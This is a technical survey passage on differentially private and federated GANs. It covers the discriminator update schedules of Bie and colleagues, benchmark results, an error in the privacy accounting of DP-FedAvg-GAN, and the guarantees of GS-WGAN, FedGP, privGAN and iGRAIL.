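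Tests on tabular data suggest that private GANs can lose common patterns as well. Cormode and colleagues describe Tao and colleagues' comparison of 12 private methods on seven datasets. Most of the GANs struggled to reproduce even how often each value occurs in a single column, such as the share of patients in each age group. Cormode and colleagues also describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which raising ε did not improve DP-CTGAN, a private GAN for tables, while PATE-GAN improved only above an ε of about 3. This suggests that the amount of noise is not the only problem, because a larger ε means less noise and should have helped steadily.

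### More discriminator updates for each generator update

Bie and colleagues suspected that earlier DP-GANs performed badly because their designers kept training schedules meant for GANs trained without noise. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by varying n_D, the number of discriminator updates for each generator update.

They measured quality in two ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of image features, as computed by a pretrained network, between real and generated images. Lower is better. They also trained a classifier on 60,000 generated images and measured its accuracy on real ones. Their main results for MNIST at ε = 10 were:

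| Training method | FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| n_D = 1 | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| n_D = 1, best noise level | 127.1 | 57.5% |
| n_D = 50 | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| Larger batches, n_D retuned | 13.2 | 94.0% |
| Larger batches, n_D adjusted during training | 12.8 | 95.1% |
| No privacy | 3.4 | 97.0% |

Raising n_D, the number of discriminator updates per generator update, from 1 to 50 used no extra privacy budget, because the discriminator still made 450,000 noisy updates. The number of generator updates fell from 450,000 to 9,000. An n_D of 200 was too high, because the generator made only 2,250 updates and had not finished learning when the privacy budget ran out.

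The discriminator's accuracy helps explain the improvement. Without privacy, it settled at about 60%. With noise and n_D = 1, it fell to 50% at the start of training, which is no better than guessing, and never recovered. A larger n_D gave the discriminator time to regain its advantage before the generator changed again.

At n_D = 10, the generator produced its best results after 50,000 discriminator updates, at an ε of only about 2.85, and then deteriorated. By 150,000 updates, many of its sixes and sevens were slight variations of the same image. Sixes and sevens are about as common as the other digits in MNIST, so mode collapse can remove variety from common kinds of record too.

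To check the explanation, Bie and colleagues trained a GAN without noise, saved it at three points, and continued training from each point with noise. When n_D was low, the discriminator became less accurate and the images got worse, even though both networks had started in good condition. At n_D = 50, the discriminator was about as accurate as it was without noise, and the images kept improving. This is good evidence that the imbalance causes much of the damage.

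Reducing the noise worked less well than taking more discriminator updates. Less noise uses up the privacy budget faster, and at the lowest noise level tested, z = 0.4, the budget allowed only 360 discriminator updates. Larger batches worked better. With a batch size of B = 2,048 and a noise level of z = 4, the noise in one update is about 1.3 times as long as the longest possible sum of gradients, compared with about five times in the baseline. The best n_D was then only 5.

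The remaining gap was larger at stronger privacy and on harder images. At ε = 1, the best accuracy on MNIST was 81.3%. On FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), it was 74.7% at ε = 10 and 69.1% at ε = 1, compared with 79.5% for the GAN without privacy. These ε values cover only a single training run. A hospital would also have to count the privacy lost by trying many settings on the same private data.

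Even the baseline with a well-chosen n_D did better than the published results for PATE-GAN and other private GANs. PATE-GAN reached 66.7% on MNIST at ε = 10 and 41.7% at ε = 1, while the baseline reached 93.0% and 76.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the older figures came from other papers, which used different networks and classifiers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that PATE-GAN's early advantage came mostly from its competitors being badly tuned.

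### Private image GANs in recent benchmarks

DPImageBench compares methods more fairly, using similar network sizes and the same evaluation for each. It includes 12 methods and seven sensitive datasets, and its privacy guarantees protect single images. Its DP-GAN uses a different network from that of Bie and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The table compares how accurately two classifiers label real images, one trained on DP-GAN's images and the other on the real data.

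| Dataset | DP-GAN, ε = 1 | DP-GAN, ε = 10 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.4% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 26.2% | 30.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.0% | 1.7% | 74.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 39.4% | 38.2% | 97.5% |
| CelebA (faces, 2 classes) | 77.9% | 89.2% | 97.7% |
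| Camelyon (tissue scans, 2 classes) | 83.2% | 79.6% | 87.7% |

DP-GAN is useful for digits and some two-class tasks, but it fails on varied photographs. The result for tissue scans is encouraging for hospitals, though the task was only to sort small images into two classes. On four of the seven datasets, accuracy was slightly lower at ε = 10 than at ε = 1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they fit the finding for tabular data that weaker privacy does not reliably improve a GAN.

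Part of the problem is that the generated images lack variety. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, 67% of DP-GAN's images closely resembled some real image, the highest share of any method, but only 1% of the real images had a close match among the generated ones. The GAN had learned to produce only a few kinds of plausible image.

Larger images were harder still. Gong and colleagues shrank most of the colour images to 32 × 32 pixels for the main comparison. DP-GAN's accuracy on faces at ε = 10 fell from 89.2% at that size to 61.8% at 64 × 64. At 128 × 128 it was 39.9%, worse than guessing between the two classes. Larger networks did not reliably help on CIFAR-10, since they are harder to train and need more noise in total.

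Researchers have largely turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step and need no discriminator. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use no public data. At ε = 1, DP-GAN still beat DPDM, an early private diffusion model, in classifier accuracy on three of five datasets. The paper's own method, FETA-Pro, beat DP-GAN on all five. It is mainly a diffusion model, but it also uses a GAN's generator, trained to match noisy summaries of the real images rather than fool a discriminator. Even FETA-Pro reached only 37.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, so removing the discriminator does not solve the whole problem.

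Starting from a model trained on public images helps much more. PrivImage, a diffusion model pretrained on selected public images, reached 74.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 in DPImageBench. *DP-SAPF* (2026) similarly adapts public versions of Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, to private data.

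## How does DP-FedAvg-GAN work, and what privacy did it achieve?

DP-FedAvg-GAN trains one GAN on data stored on many phones, with a trusted server that coordinates the rounds and adds the noise. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* introduced it in 2019, when its authors knew of no earlier GAN that combined federated learning with differential privacy. They wanted to help engineers find faults in data they are not allowed to look at, so rough images were good enough.

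### One round of training

Let N be the number of eligible users and q the fraction of them who take part in each round. The server holds the current discriminator and generator and repeats the following steps.

1. The server picks qN different users at random and sends both networks to their phones.
2. Each phone divides its real images into batches. For each batch, it generates the same number of artificial images and takes one gradient step on the discriminator.
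3. The phone clips its discriminator update to length S and sends it to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, adds noise, and applies the result to the discriminator.
5. The privacy accountant records the round.
6. The server trains the generator against the new discriminator for several steps, without contacting the phones.

If Δₖ is the clipped update from user k and θ_D the discriminator's parameters, step 4 is

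θ_D ← θ_D + (1/qN) · ΣΔₖ + noise,  with σ = zS/(qN).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter.

Each phone clips its whole update once per round, after all its local steps, so the privacy guarantee is at user level. The generator has the same guarantee by post-processing.

### Who has to be trusted?

Users have to trust the server, which sees each phone's update before adding noise. The published algorithm does not include secure aggregation. Users also rely on the server to pick participants at random and keep the choice secret, because this random selection lowers the calculated privacy loss.

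Each participating phone receives the current discriminator and generator, so a curious user who joins many rounds can collect many versions of both. The privacy loss is calculated for an attacker who sees every version. The guarantee is therefore meant to hold against other users as well as the engineers who receive the finished generator.

### Finding a bug in images that nobody may look at

Augenstein and colleagues imagine a banking app that reads handwritten cheques. A classifier on the phone identifies each character. A software update introduces a bug that swaps black and white before the images reach the classifier. The engineers notice that users are correcting more characters than usual, but they cannot inspect the images to find out why.

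The simulation used Federated EMNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of letters and digits from 3,400 writers, each of whom stood for one phone user. The bug inverted the images on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one GAN on the 425 users whose characters the classifier read best, and another on the 2,125 users whose characters it read worst. Each GAN trained for 1,000 rounds with 10 users per round, S = 0.1 and z = 0.01. Comparing the two sets of generated images made the inversion obvious. They then removed the bug and trained two new GANs, whose images no longer showed the inversion.

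Recognising an inverted image is an easy test. Augenstein and colleagues judged the images by eye and acknowledged that their quality was relatively low. In *Using Autoencoders on Differentially Private Federated Learning GANs*, Schram, Wang and Liang (2022) reran the simulation with the published code, without the bug and only with users whose classifier accuracy was above 93%. They obtained a Fréchet inception distance of about 200 (lower is better) and a classifier accuracy of 60%. The best private GAN of Bie and colleagues scored about 13 at ε = 10 on MNIST, an easier dataset without letters. Removing the noise in the rerun made the images only slightly more readable, so noise was not the main problem.

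The simulation gave essentially no privacy, with an ε of about 9.99 million. Each user in the smaller group took part in about 24 rounds on average, and the noise in each round was a hundredth of what one user could contribute.

### From 10 phones to 1,000

Augenstein and colleagues argued that the same method would be private with many more users. In the simulation, the noise in the average update was

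σ = 0.01 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.0001.

With 1,000 users per round and z = 1, it would be

σ = 1 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

The discriminator would receive an equally noisy average in both cases, so the images should be about as good. But each person's contribution to the average would be a hundred times smaller, so the same noise would hide it much better. For a given image quality, the amount of privacy therefore depends on the number of users per round.

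The number of eligible users also affects privacy, because each person takes part less often when the pool is larger. Augenstein and colleagues considered an app with 2 million users. If an eighth of them, or 250,000, belonged to the high-accuracy group, each would take part in four rounds on average, and the calculated ε would be 2.38. For the low-accuracy group, with 1.25 million users, ε would be 1.48. With 10,000 eligible users and the same settings, their method gives an ε of about 67.

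No single run produced both useful images and meaningful privacy. The images come from runs with an ε of nearly 10 million, and the ε of 2.38 is for a hypothetical run. Schram and colleagues also tested only the small simulation.

The argument depends on image quality staying the same when the noise multiplier and the number of users grow together. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to private training, calls this a useful assumption for large enough batches and cites two studies that confirmed it for next-word prediction models. It also warns that very large batches can make a model perform worse on new data. For a GAN, averaging over more users should help by smoothing out differences between them, but it could also affect the balance between the generator and discriminator in unexpected ways. The assumption is plausible, but an actual run with 1,000 users per round would be much better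 evidence.

Augenstein and colleagues did carry out such a run for text, training language models on posts by about 342,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 5,000 users per round and z = 1. They reported an ε of 9.22. The models' output revealed a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences.

### Does the calculated ε hold?

The published figures contain a mistake that makes the privacy look stronger than it is. Calculating ε requires the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the sum of the updates. DP-FedAvg-GAN adds noise as if the sensitivity were S, but with rounds of a fixed size it is 2S.

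Suppose that one user's update has length S and every other user's update has the same length but points in the opposite direction. If the server picks this user, they replace someone else in the round, so the sum of the updates changes by 2S. The privacy accounting is based on a change of only S, so a stated noise multiplier of 1 is really 0.5.

*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) proved that batches of a fixed size need exactly twice the noise of batches that include each person independently, even when neighbouring datasets differ only by adding or removing one person. In one example, with 10,000 rounds, a sampling rate of 0.001 and z = 0.8, ε rises from 0.96 with independent selection to 15.26 with fixed-size batches. *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*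 (Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in sensitivity.

Augenstein and colleagues used the accountant from Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2018), *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*. It assumes fixed-size batches and defines neighbouring datasets by replacing one record with another. Replacing a user can reverse an update and change the sum by 2S. The accountant therefore fits how the server picks users, but not how much noise the server adds.

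Entering z = 1 into this accountant reproduces the published values. Entering the correct value, z = 0.5, gives much larger ones:

| Group | Eligible users | Published ε | Corrected ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, bug present | 250,000 | 2.38 | 18.8 |
| Either group, bug fixed | 500,000 | 1.79 | 10.8 |
| Low accuracy, bug present | 1,250,000 | 1.48 | 9.5 |

In all three rows, δ is one hundredth of 1/N. The corrected values are upper limits, and a more precise accountant might lower them. But Lebeda and colleagues used a precise accountant in their example, so loose calculation alone doesn't explain the large increase there. The corrected values also refer to replacing a person's data, which is a stronger guarantee than one for adding or removing a person at the same ε.

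Another definition of neighbouring datasets, called "zero-out", does not justify the published figures. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses this definition, which replaces one person's record with an empty one that contributes nothing. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that this is close in meaning to adding or removing a person, but keeps the dataset the same size. If the server has already chosen the participants, emptying one record changes the sum by at most S. But the accountant's calculation also includes the privacy gained from random selection, which requires comparing rounds that include the person with rounds in which another user takes that place. The sums from those rounds can still differ by 2S.

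Augenstein and colleagues wrote that fixed-size rounds have "minor but non-trivial ramifications" for the privacy calculation. But for the high-accuracy group, they make the difference between reasonable privacy and very little.

There are two ways to correct the scheme. The server can double the noise multiplier to z = 2 and use 2,000 users per round, which keeps σ at 0.0001. If the number of eligible users also doubles, to 500,000, the accountant again gives an ε of 2.38. Or the server can include each user independently with probability q, so that adding one user doesn't remove another from the round. The sensitivity is then S, and the standard formula gives an ε of about 2.05 for the original 250,000 users with z = 1.

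However, *How to DP-fy ML* says random selection is very challenging to guarantee on real phones in current systems. It recommends DP-FTRL, a training method whose privacy does not depend on random selection. Google used DP-FTRL to train a Spanish next-word model for its phone keyboard, with an ε of 8.9 per device. That model is not a GAN, but it shows that user-level privacy is possible across a large network of phones.

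### Training several GANs on the same people

Each ε above covers a single GAN, but finding the bug requires two GANs, and checking the repair requires two more. The total privacy loss depends on how many of them train on each person's data.

Augenstein and colleagues divided users by accuracy, and while the bug was present, no user belonged to both groups. When groups are separate, the total ε is the larger of their two values rather than the sum, a rule called parallel composition. However, a person could contribute again to one of the GANs trained after the bug was fixed. The accuracy thresholds that separated the groups also came from users' data, and the published ε does not cover that use.

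A second experiment divided the images instead of the users. One GAN trained on images the classifier had classified correctly, and the other on images it had misclassified. With the bug present, the first GAN used data from 2,905 of the 3,400 users and the second from 3,340, so at least 2,845 users contributed to both. The published ε values for an app with 2 million users were 1.47 and 1.40, for a total of 2.87. Adding the values for the two GANs trained after the bug was fixed brings the total to 5.66.

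Adding the GANs' ε values greatly overstates the total privacy loss. The accountant tracks the loss in Rényi differential privacy and converts the total to ε at the end, which adds a fixed amount that depends mainly on δ. This conversion accounts for about 1.46 of the first GAN's ε of 1.47, and the 1,000 rounds of training account for only about 0.01. With a single accountant and one conversion, the total ε is about 1.48 for both GANs and about 1.50 for all four.

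These totals use the published sensitivity. With the correct sensitivity, ε is about 8.5 for the first GAN alone and about 9.6 for the first two together. A second GAN therefore adds relatively little to ε in a large app, provided that one privacy accountant covers both. Augenstein and colleagues advise including any other models trained on the same data in the total, which for the banking app could include the classifier itself.

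### The privacy cost of tuning

Finding good settings can require many more training runs than the final task does. GANs are sensitive to the learning rate, the clipping bound and the number of steps for each network. If engineers try twenty combinations on private data and keep the one with the best images, their choice depends on all twenty runs. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that researchers still commonly tune a private method exhaustively but count the privacy loss of only one run.

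Twenty runs at the published ε of 2.38 add up to 47.6. Tracking them all with a single privacy accountant gives a total of about 8.7, more than three times the ε of one run. Releasing only the best run can sometimes give a lower total. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) describes a result by Liu and Talwar in which choosing among runs that are each ε-private, with δ = 0, can have a total of 3ε. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a tighter analysis for random search, in which engineers test randomly chosen settings. If they score the images against private data, the scores must be differentially private too.

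Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget. Augenstein and colleagues in effect did this, because Federated EMNIST is public. A bank could choose the settings on EMNIST and then train once on its customers' images, but this would work well only if the two sets of images were similar. *How to DP-fy ML* suggests first choosing the clipping bound with the noise turned off. Doing this on customers' data would give no differential privacy. Augenstein and colleagues concluded that a practical federated GAN should need very little tuning, since too much experimentation uses up the privacy budget.

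### Ten hospitals instead of a million phones

The scaling argument does not apply to a federation of ten hospitals. If each hospital is one client and all ten take part in every round, a noise level of σ = 0.0001 again requires z = 0.01, which gives each hospital no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem either. Without random selection, 1,000 rounds with an ε of 10 for each hospital, at δ = 0.01, would require a noise multiplier of about 13. With S = 0.1, the noise in the average update would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than 1,300 times that in the experiment. The hospitals could reduce the noise by training for fewer rounds, but ten institutions are too few to hide the contribution of any one of them.

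Hospitals therefore need to protect individual scans instead, by running DP-SGD locally. *FedUDG* (2026) describes such a method for federated training across different kinds of data, though not for a GAN. Each client decides independently for each record whether to include it in a batch, and keeps its own privacy accountant. The server follows the protocol but may inspect the messages. A hospital can easily select records this way because it controls them, and doing so avoids the sensitivity mistake in DP-FedAvg-GAN.

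If every scan belongs to only one hospital, then by parallel composition each scan's privacy loss is bounded by its own hospital's ε, not by the sum over all ten hospitals. However, each hospital has to add noise at every local training step, whereas a phone in DP-FedAvg-GAN can take several steps without noise and clip the resulting update once.

Converting this into a guarantee for patients weakens both ε and δ. When one person has k records, δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. In an example from *How to DP-fy ML* with 20 records per person, a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a personal guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A hospital can limit how many scans it uses from each patient, or clip all of a patient's scans together. Either choice protects patients better but gives the GAN less information from each of them.

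### Attempts to improve it and open problems

Schram and colleagues tried to improve the images with an autoencoder, a network they trained to remove noise from pictures. They applied it to the GAN's intermediate results after each round. The images became much worse, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 2,500 and a classifier accuracy of 18%. They had trained the autoencoder for one fixed amount of noise, and it covered the generated images with a grey layer. A denoiser that can handle different amounts of noise might do better, but it would not fix the noisy training that produced the images.

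Augenstein and colleagues did not determine how common a fault must be before a GAN reproduces it. The bug in their image experiment affected half of the phones. Their text models detected a bug that affected 10% of sentences, but GANs may have more trouble with rare faults because of mode collapse. Having more users does not necessarily help, since a bug that affects 1% of users also affects only about 1% of the updates in each round.

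They also used a simple GAN from a tutorial and asked which networks and loss functions would tolerate clipping and noise better. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a later method, DP-GAN-MI, which uses a pretrained network to turn each image into a compact description and then trains an ordinary private GAN on those descriptions instead of on pixels. DP-GAN-MI is designed for data held in one place, and a federated version would need a suitable pretrained network on every client.

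Some uses need much better images than finding the bug did. Augenstein and colleagues hoped that people could eventually label artificial images instead of private ones to train new classifiers. They also suggested sending a private generator to phones to supply artificial examples of other people's data, which some training methods need for comparison. For instance, a face recognition model learns to tell its user from other people, but a phone may hold pictures of only one person.

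## How do other private federated GANs place the noise, and what do they guarantee?

In DP-FedAvg-GAN, the server adds noise to the average of the phones' discriminator updates, so users have to trust the server. In other designs, the client adds noise while training the discriminator or adds it to the feedback the discriminator gives the generator. Some designs add no noise and rely on keeping certain networks private. These choices determine whose data the privacy guarantee covers and who has to be honest for it to hold.

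### GS-WGAN: noise on the feedback to the generator

*GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) makes only the discriminator's feedback to the generator private. Because a data holder publishes only the generator, the discriminator can train on real records without noise, as long as nobody else ever sees it.

For a generated image x = G(u), the chain rule splits the gradient of the generator's loss L into two factors:

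∂L/∂θ_G = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ_G)

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the loss, which depends on real data because it comes from the discriminator. The second is the effect of the generator's parameters θ_G on each pixel, which involves no real data. GS-WGAN clips the first factor to length 1, adds Gaussian noise to each entry, and multiplies the result by the second factor. The resulting generator update is private by post-processing.

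This method adds noise to far fewer numbers than DP-SGD does. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, whereas the discriminator that Bie and colleagues used has 1.72 million parameters. The number of noisy entries stays the same when the networks grow, which let Chen and colleagues use deeper networks than earlier private GANs. However, the number increases with image size, reaching 49,152 for a 128 × 128 colour photograph.

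Clipping also shortens gradients less, because training a Wasserstein GAN pushes the length of the critic's gradient for an image towards 1. A clipping bound of 1 therefore removes little, and nobody has to search for a good bound using private data. With standard losses, Chen and colleagues observed gradient lengths of about 12 ± 10, which a bound near 1 would shorten drastically.

At the paper's noise scale of 1.07, the noise for one small image still has a length of about 30, while the gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can work because noise from different images and updates partly cancels out, and because the discriminator stays accurate. However, each generated image is another query to the discriminator, so a batch of B images has B times the privacy loss of a single image, measured in Rényi differential privacy.

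On MNIST, at a reported ε of 10, GS-WGAN's images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 61.3, compared with 179.2 for a GAN trained with DP-SGD. Classifiers trained on GS-WGAN's images reached 80% accuracy, compared with 63% for those trained on the DP-SGD GAN's images. Images from a non-private GAN gave only 84%, so noise caused little of GS-WGAN's remaining gap to real data. Bie and colleagues later got better results from a well-tuned DP-GAN, which suggests that part of GS-WGAN's lead came from comparison with a weak baseline.

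### The federated version and its ε

In the federated version, each client first trains its own discriminator against a local practice generator. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The server picks one client at random and sends it generated images.
2. The client trains its discriminator on these images and its real ones.
3. The client computes the gradient for each generated image, clips it, adds noise and sends it back.
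4. The server uses the noisy gradients to update the shared generator.

The client usually takes several discriminator steps before each generator update. This resembles MD-GAN, but clients never swap discriminators. Even if all of a client's records change, each clipped gradient can change by at most 2, so the noise protects all of the client's data before the server sees anything.

Chen and colleagues repeated the debugging test from the DP-FedAvg-GAN experiment, a search for inverted images, and the inversion was easy to see. To measure quality, they trained on 866 Federated EMNIST users for 30,000 generator updates and got an FID of 60.8, about 28% of DP-FedAvg-GAN's. Each generator update required about 150 kB of traffic per client instead of 39 MB.

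The reported ε of 599 is far below the 9.99 million of the DP-FedAvg-GAN simulation, but it still gives no meaningful protection. The δ of 1/866 was also too large, because δ should be below one over the number of users.

We can check the ε of 599 by counting the noisy gradients the server receives from each client. On average, the server picks each client for about 35 of the 30,000 updates. With 32 images per update, it receives about 1,100 noisy gradients from each client, and their combined privacy loss gives an ε of about 599. The count rightly does not reduce ε for random client selection, because an untrusted server knows which client it picked.

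By the same check, the ε of 10 published for the centralised experiment is too low. The data holder divides 60,000 images into 1,000 parts, trains a discriminator on each part and picks one discriminator at random for each of 20,000 updates. The published value matches a calculation that treats every generated image as a separate random pick, but each pick is used for a whole batch, so all 32 gradients depend on the same part of the data. Counting as in the federated experiment gives an ε of about 390. Taking into account that the picks are secret would lower this somewhat, but it would remain far above 10.

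Both counts use 1.07 as the noise multiplier z, the ratio of the noise to the largest possible change. That change is 2, so the noise is 2.14. The paper's formula instead multiplies 1.07 by the clipping bound of 1, which gives noise of 1.07. If the experiments used that smaller amount, both values of ε would be higher still.

### FedGP: average-case privacy

*Federated Generative Privacy*, by Triastcyn and Faltings, presents FedGP, which adds no noise. Clients keep their discriminators and combine their generator updates by secure aggregation. Triastcyn and Faltings found it "extremely difficult to train GANs" with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. They knew of no sound method that worked beyond very simple datasets. They therefore estimated, after training, how much FedGP's artificial data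 reveal.

Their measure uses the privacy loss L, the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome is with a record than without it. Differential privacy, in a slightly stronger form than the usual definition, requires

Pr(L > ε) ≤ δ.

Differential average-case privacy requires only that

Pr(E[|L|] > μ) ≤ γ.

The first condition limits the loss for any pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas the second limits the average loss for data drawn from an observed distribution. A μ of 0.01 means that a typical person's data change the probability of an outcome by about 1% on average.

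A low average privacy loss can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a GAN trained on 1,000 patients reveals nothing about 999 of them but has a privacy loss of 5 for the last one. An observer's estimate of the odds that this patient took part could then rise by a factor of about 148. The average loss would still be only 0.005, lower than some of the values reported for FedGP.

The estimate can also miss memorisation, one of the failures that matter most for privacy, because it assumes a properly trained GAN. Measuring a record's effect directly would mean retraining the GAN without it, which takes too much computation to do repeatedly. Triastcyn and Faltings instead delete the artificial records closest to the real one and estimate how much the distribution of artificial data changes. They delete as many as there are artificial records per real record, so if the two sets are equally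 large, they delete one. If the GAN has memorised a patient's scan and produced 50 near-copies, deleting one leaves 49, and the estimate barely changes.

On MNIST, μ ranged from 0.0020 to 0.0117, and on face photographs it was 0.0009. The reported γ of 10⁻¹⁵ reflects statistical confidence in the estimated average, not how likely the GAN is to expose a particular person. The estimate covers only the artificial data, not the averaged generators that clients receive during training.

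A classifier trained on FedGP's artificial images reached 96.2% accuracy on real ones when clients held an average of 2,000 digits each. With 500 per client, it reached 79.5%, because each discriminator had so little data to learn from. FedGP avoided the loss of quality from noise by relying on average-case privacy, which does not guarantee privacy for any individual.

### privGAN: a shared discriminator that sees only artificial data

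Rajotte and Ng (2020), in *Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture*, also avoided noise. They imagined two banks that want to learn from each other's fraudulent signatures. Each bank trains its own generator and discriminator. A shared discriminator receives only artificial signatures and is trained to identify which bank's generator produced each one. The generators are penalised when it is correct, so they learn to produce similar signatures. The banks share only the updates to the shared discriminator.

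Rajotte and Ng used handwritten digits in place of signatures to show that the arrangement helps data holders with few records. With 4–5% of the training images, an ordinary local GAN produced only visual noise, while privGAN produced recognisable digits even when the other party had equally little data. Once a party held about 40% of the images, sharing no longer improved its results.

They tested privacy with a membership inference attack that ranks records by their discriminator scores. It did little better than random guessing, while the same attack on ordinary GANs usually did better as the training set grew. This is evidence of protection against that attack only. The shared discriminator never receives a real record, but it learns from generators that depend on real records, and no noise is added to limit what its updates can reveal.

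Both parties in the test also had the same mix of images. If only one bank had seen a certain kind of fraud, the shared discriminator could easily identify which bank the artificial examples came from. The penalty would then discourage that bank's generator from producing the examples the other bank needs.

### Private FL-GAN and private tables

*Private FL-GAN* (Xin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combines the Lipschitz limit, which restricts a Wasserstein critic's scores, with the sensitivity used to set the noise. As in GS-WGAN, this limit bounds the gradient with respect to an image, but does not by itself bound the gradient with respect to the critic's parameters. A design that adds noise to critic updates therefore needs a further limit, for example on the size of the parameters. Xin and colleagues prove a differential privacy guarantee, but its strength depends on ε.

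*HT-Fed-GAN* applies federated GANs to tables, such as the records of several hospitals that treat different patients with the same disease. Tables raise a privacy problem before training begins, because the hospitals need a common list of categories for each column and may also need common ranges for numerical values. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis, including its code in the list reveals that such a patient exists. The hospitals can use a public list of codes, or they can add noise when they compile their own. Adding noise uses part of the privacy budget, even if the GAN's training is private.

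### iGRAIL: a blockchain does not hide data

*iGRAIL* combines a federated GAN with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to alter. Each hospital trains a critic and a generator on its own patients' data and sends out an encrypted generator update. Before the update is averaged with the others, a program on the blockchain checks that the hospital is authorised and sent the update, and that the update has not been altered or copied from an earlier one.

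These checks protect the training from outsiders, but *iGRAIL* acknowledges that an authorised hospital can send a harmful update that passes all of them. The checks also do not limit what an update reveals. The ledger holds only verification data, but the service that averages the updates can decrypt and read them. By contrast, *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Stronger Security Guarantees* (Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues, 2023) combines differential privacy with encryption that allows computation on encrypted values.

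Privacy in iGRAIL therefore depends on the noise, and the paper is inconsistent about where it is added. In the method section, DP-SGD adds noise to the critic's gradients, which would make each generator update private at record level, even against the server. But according to the description of the experiments, the noise was added when training the local classifier, a separate network that predicts disease.

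The reported values of ε seem to come from training the classifier. The largest value for both the cancer and the heart data is 124.895, which is exactly what a standard privacy accountant gives for 40 noisy steps on a hospital's full dataset. The classifier trains for 20 rounds with two passes through the data in each, which makes 40 steps if the data fit into one batch. The generator trains for only three rounds of one pass each.

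If the noise went only into the classifier, the generator updates have no privacy bound. The classifier's bound fails too, because it trains partly on artificial records from a generator that learned from real patients without noise.

The paper's abstract reports that stronger differential privacy reduced ε by about 72.5% for the cancer data and 87.5% for the diabetes data. These percentages come from the privacy accountant's calculations after the experimenters raised the noise multiplier from 0.55 to 1.35, and they don't measure how much leakage fell. ε dropped from 124.9 to 34.3 for cancer and from 28.7 to 3.6 for diabetes. The paper warns against treating the lower cancer value as negligible leakage.

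As the noise increased, accuracy on the heart data fell from 79% to 66%, but it stayed near 96% on one diabetes dataset. Only 8.5% of the people in that dataset had diabetes, so a classifier that predicted no diabetes for everyone would be 91.5% accurate. In the main comparison on this dataset, iGRAIL correctly identified 63% of the people with diabetes, while ordinary federated learning without noise identified 90%. None of these scores measures the generator alone, because the classifiers also trained on the real records.

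### Why discriminators disagree on uneven data

All these schemes become harder to train when clients hold different kinds of data. Suppose the ten digits are split among five clients, two each. The discriminator at the client with sevens may rate a perfect artificial 7 as real, but the other four were never trained on real sevens and rate it as fake. A generator that learns from all five in turn therefore gets mostly wrong feedback about sevens. Averaging the discriminators' parameters can degrade what each has learned, leaving a network that recognises no digit well.

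Yonetani, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data*, proposed learning from the most lenient discriminator instead. Their method, Forgiver-First Update, gives each generated image x the highest score that any client's discriminator assigns to it. If pᵢ is the distribution of client i's data and p_g that of the generator, the best possible discriminator for client i is

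Dᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x) / (pᵢ(x) + p_g(x)).

This score rises with pᵢ(x), so the highest score comes from the client for whom x is most typical. The generator then trains as if it faced a single discriminator that had seen data from

p_max(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yonetani and colleagues proved that, with ideal discriminators, the generator reaches its optimum only when it matches p_max, which includes every class that any client holds.

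A variant called Forgiver-First Aggregation gives lenient discriminators more weight when averaging the scores, and learns during training how strongly to favour them. The table gives the median FID (lower is better) on MNIST with five clients.

| Overlap between clients' digits | MD-GAN | Forgiver-First Update | Forgiver-First Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 22.2 | 19.0 |
| Partial | 34.3 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
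| Full | 11.9 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

Both methods helped when clients held different digits, but MD-GAN did better when they held the same digits. On CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs, the aggregation variant still beat MD-GAN when clients had no classes in common, scoring 30.6 against 37.3 (lower is better). The simpler update scored 42.3, worse than both.

The methods also change how common each kind of record is. Suppose that ten hospitals are the same size, and that nine have only common scans, while half of the tenth's scans show a rare tumour. Then 5% of all the real scans show the tumour, but under p_max a third of the artificial scans would. This is useful for training a classifier to recognise the tumour, but misleading for anyone who wants to estimate how often it occurs.

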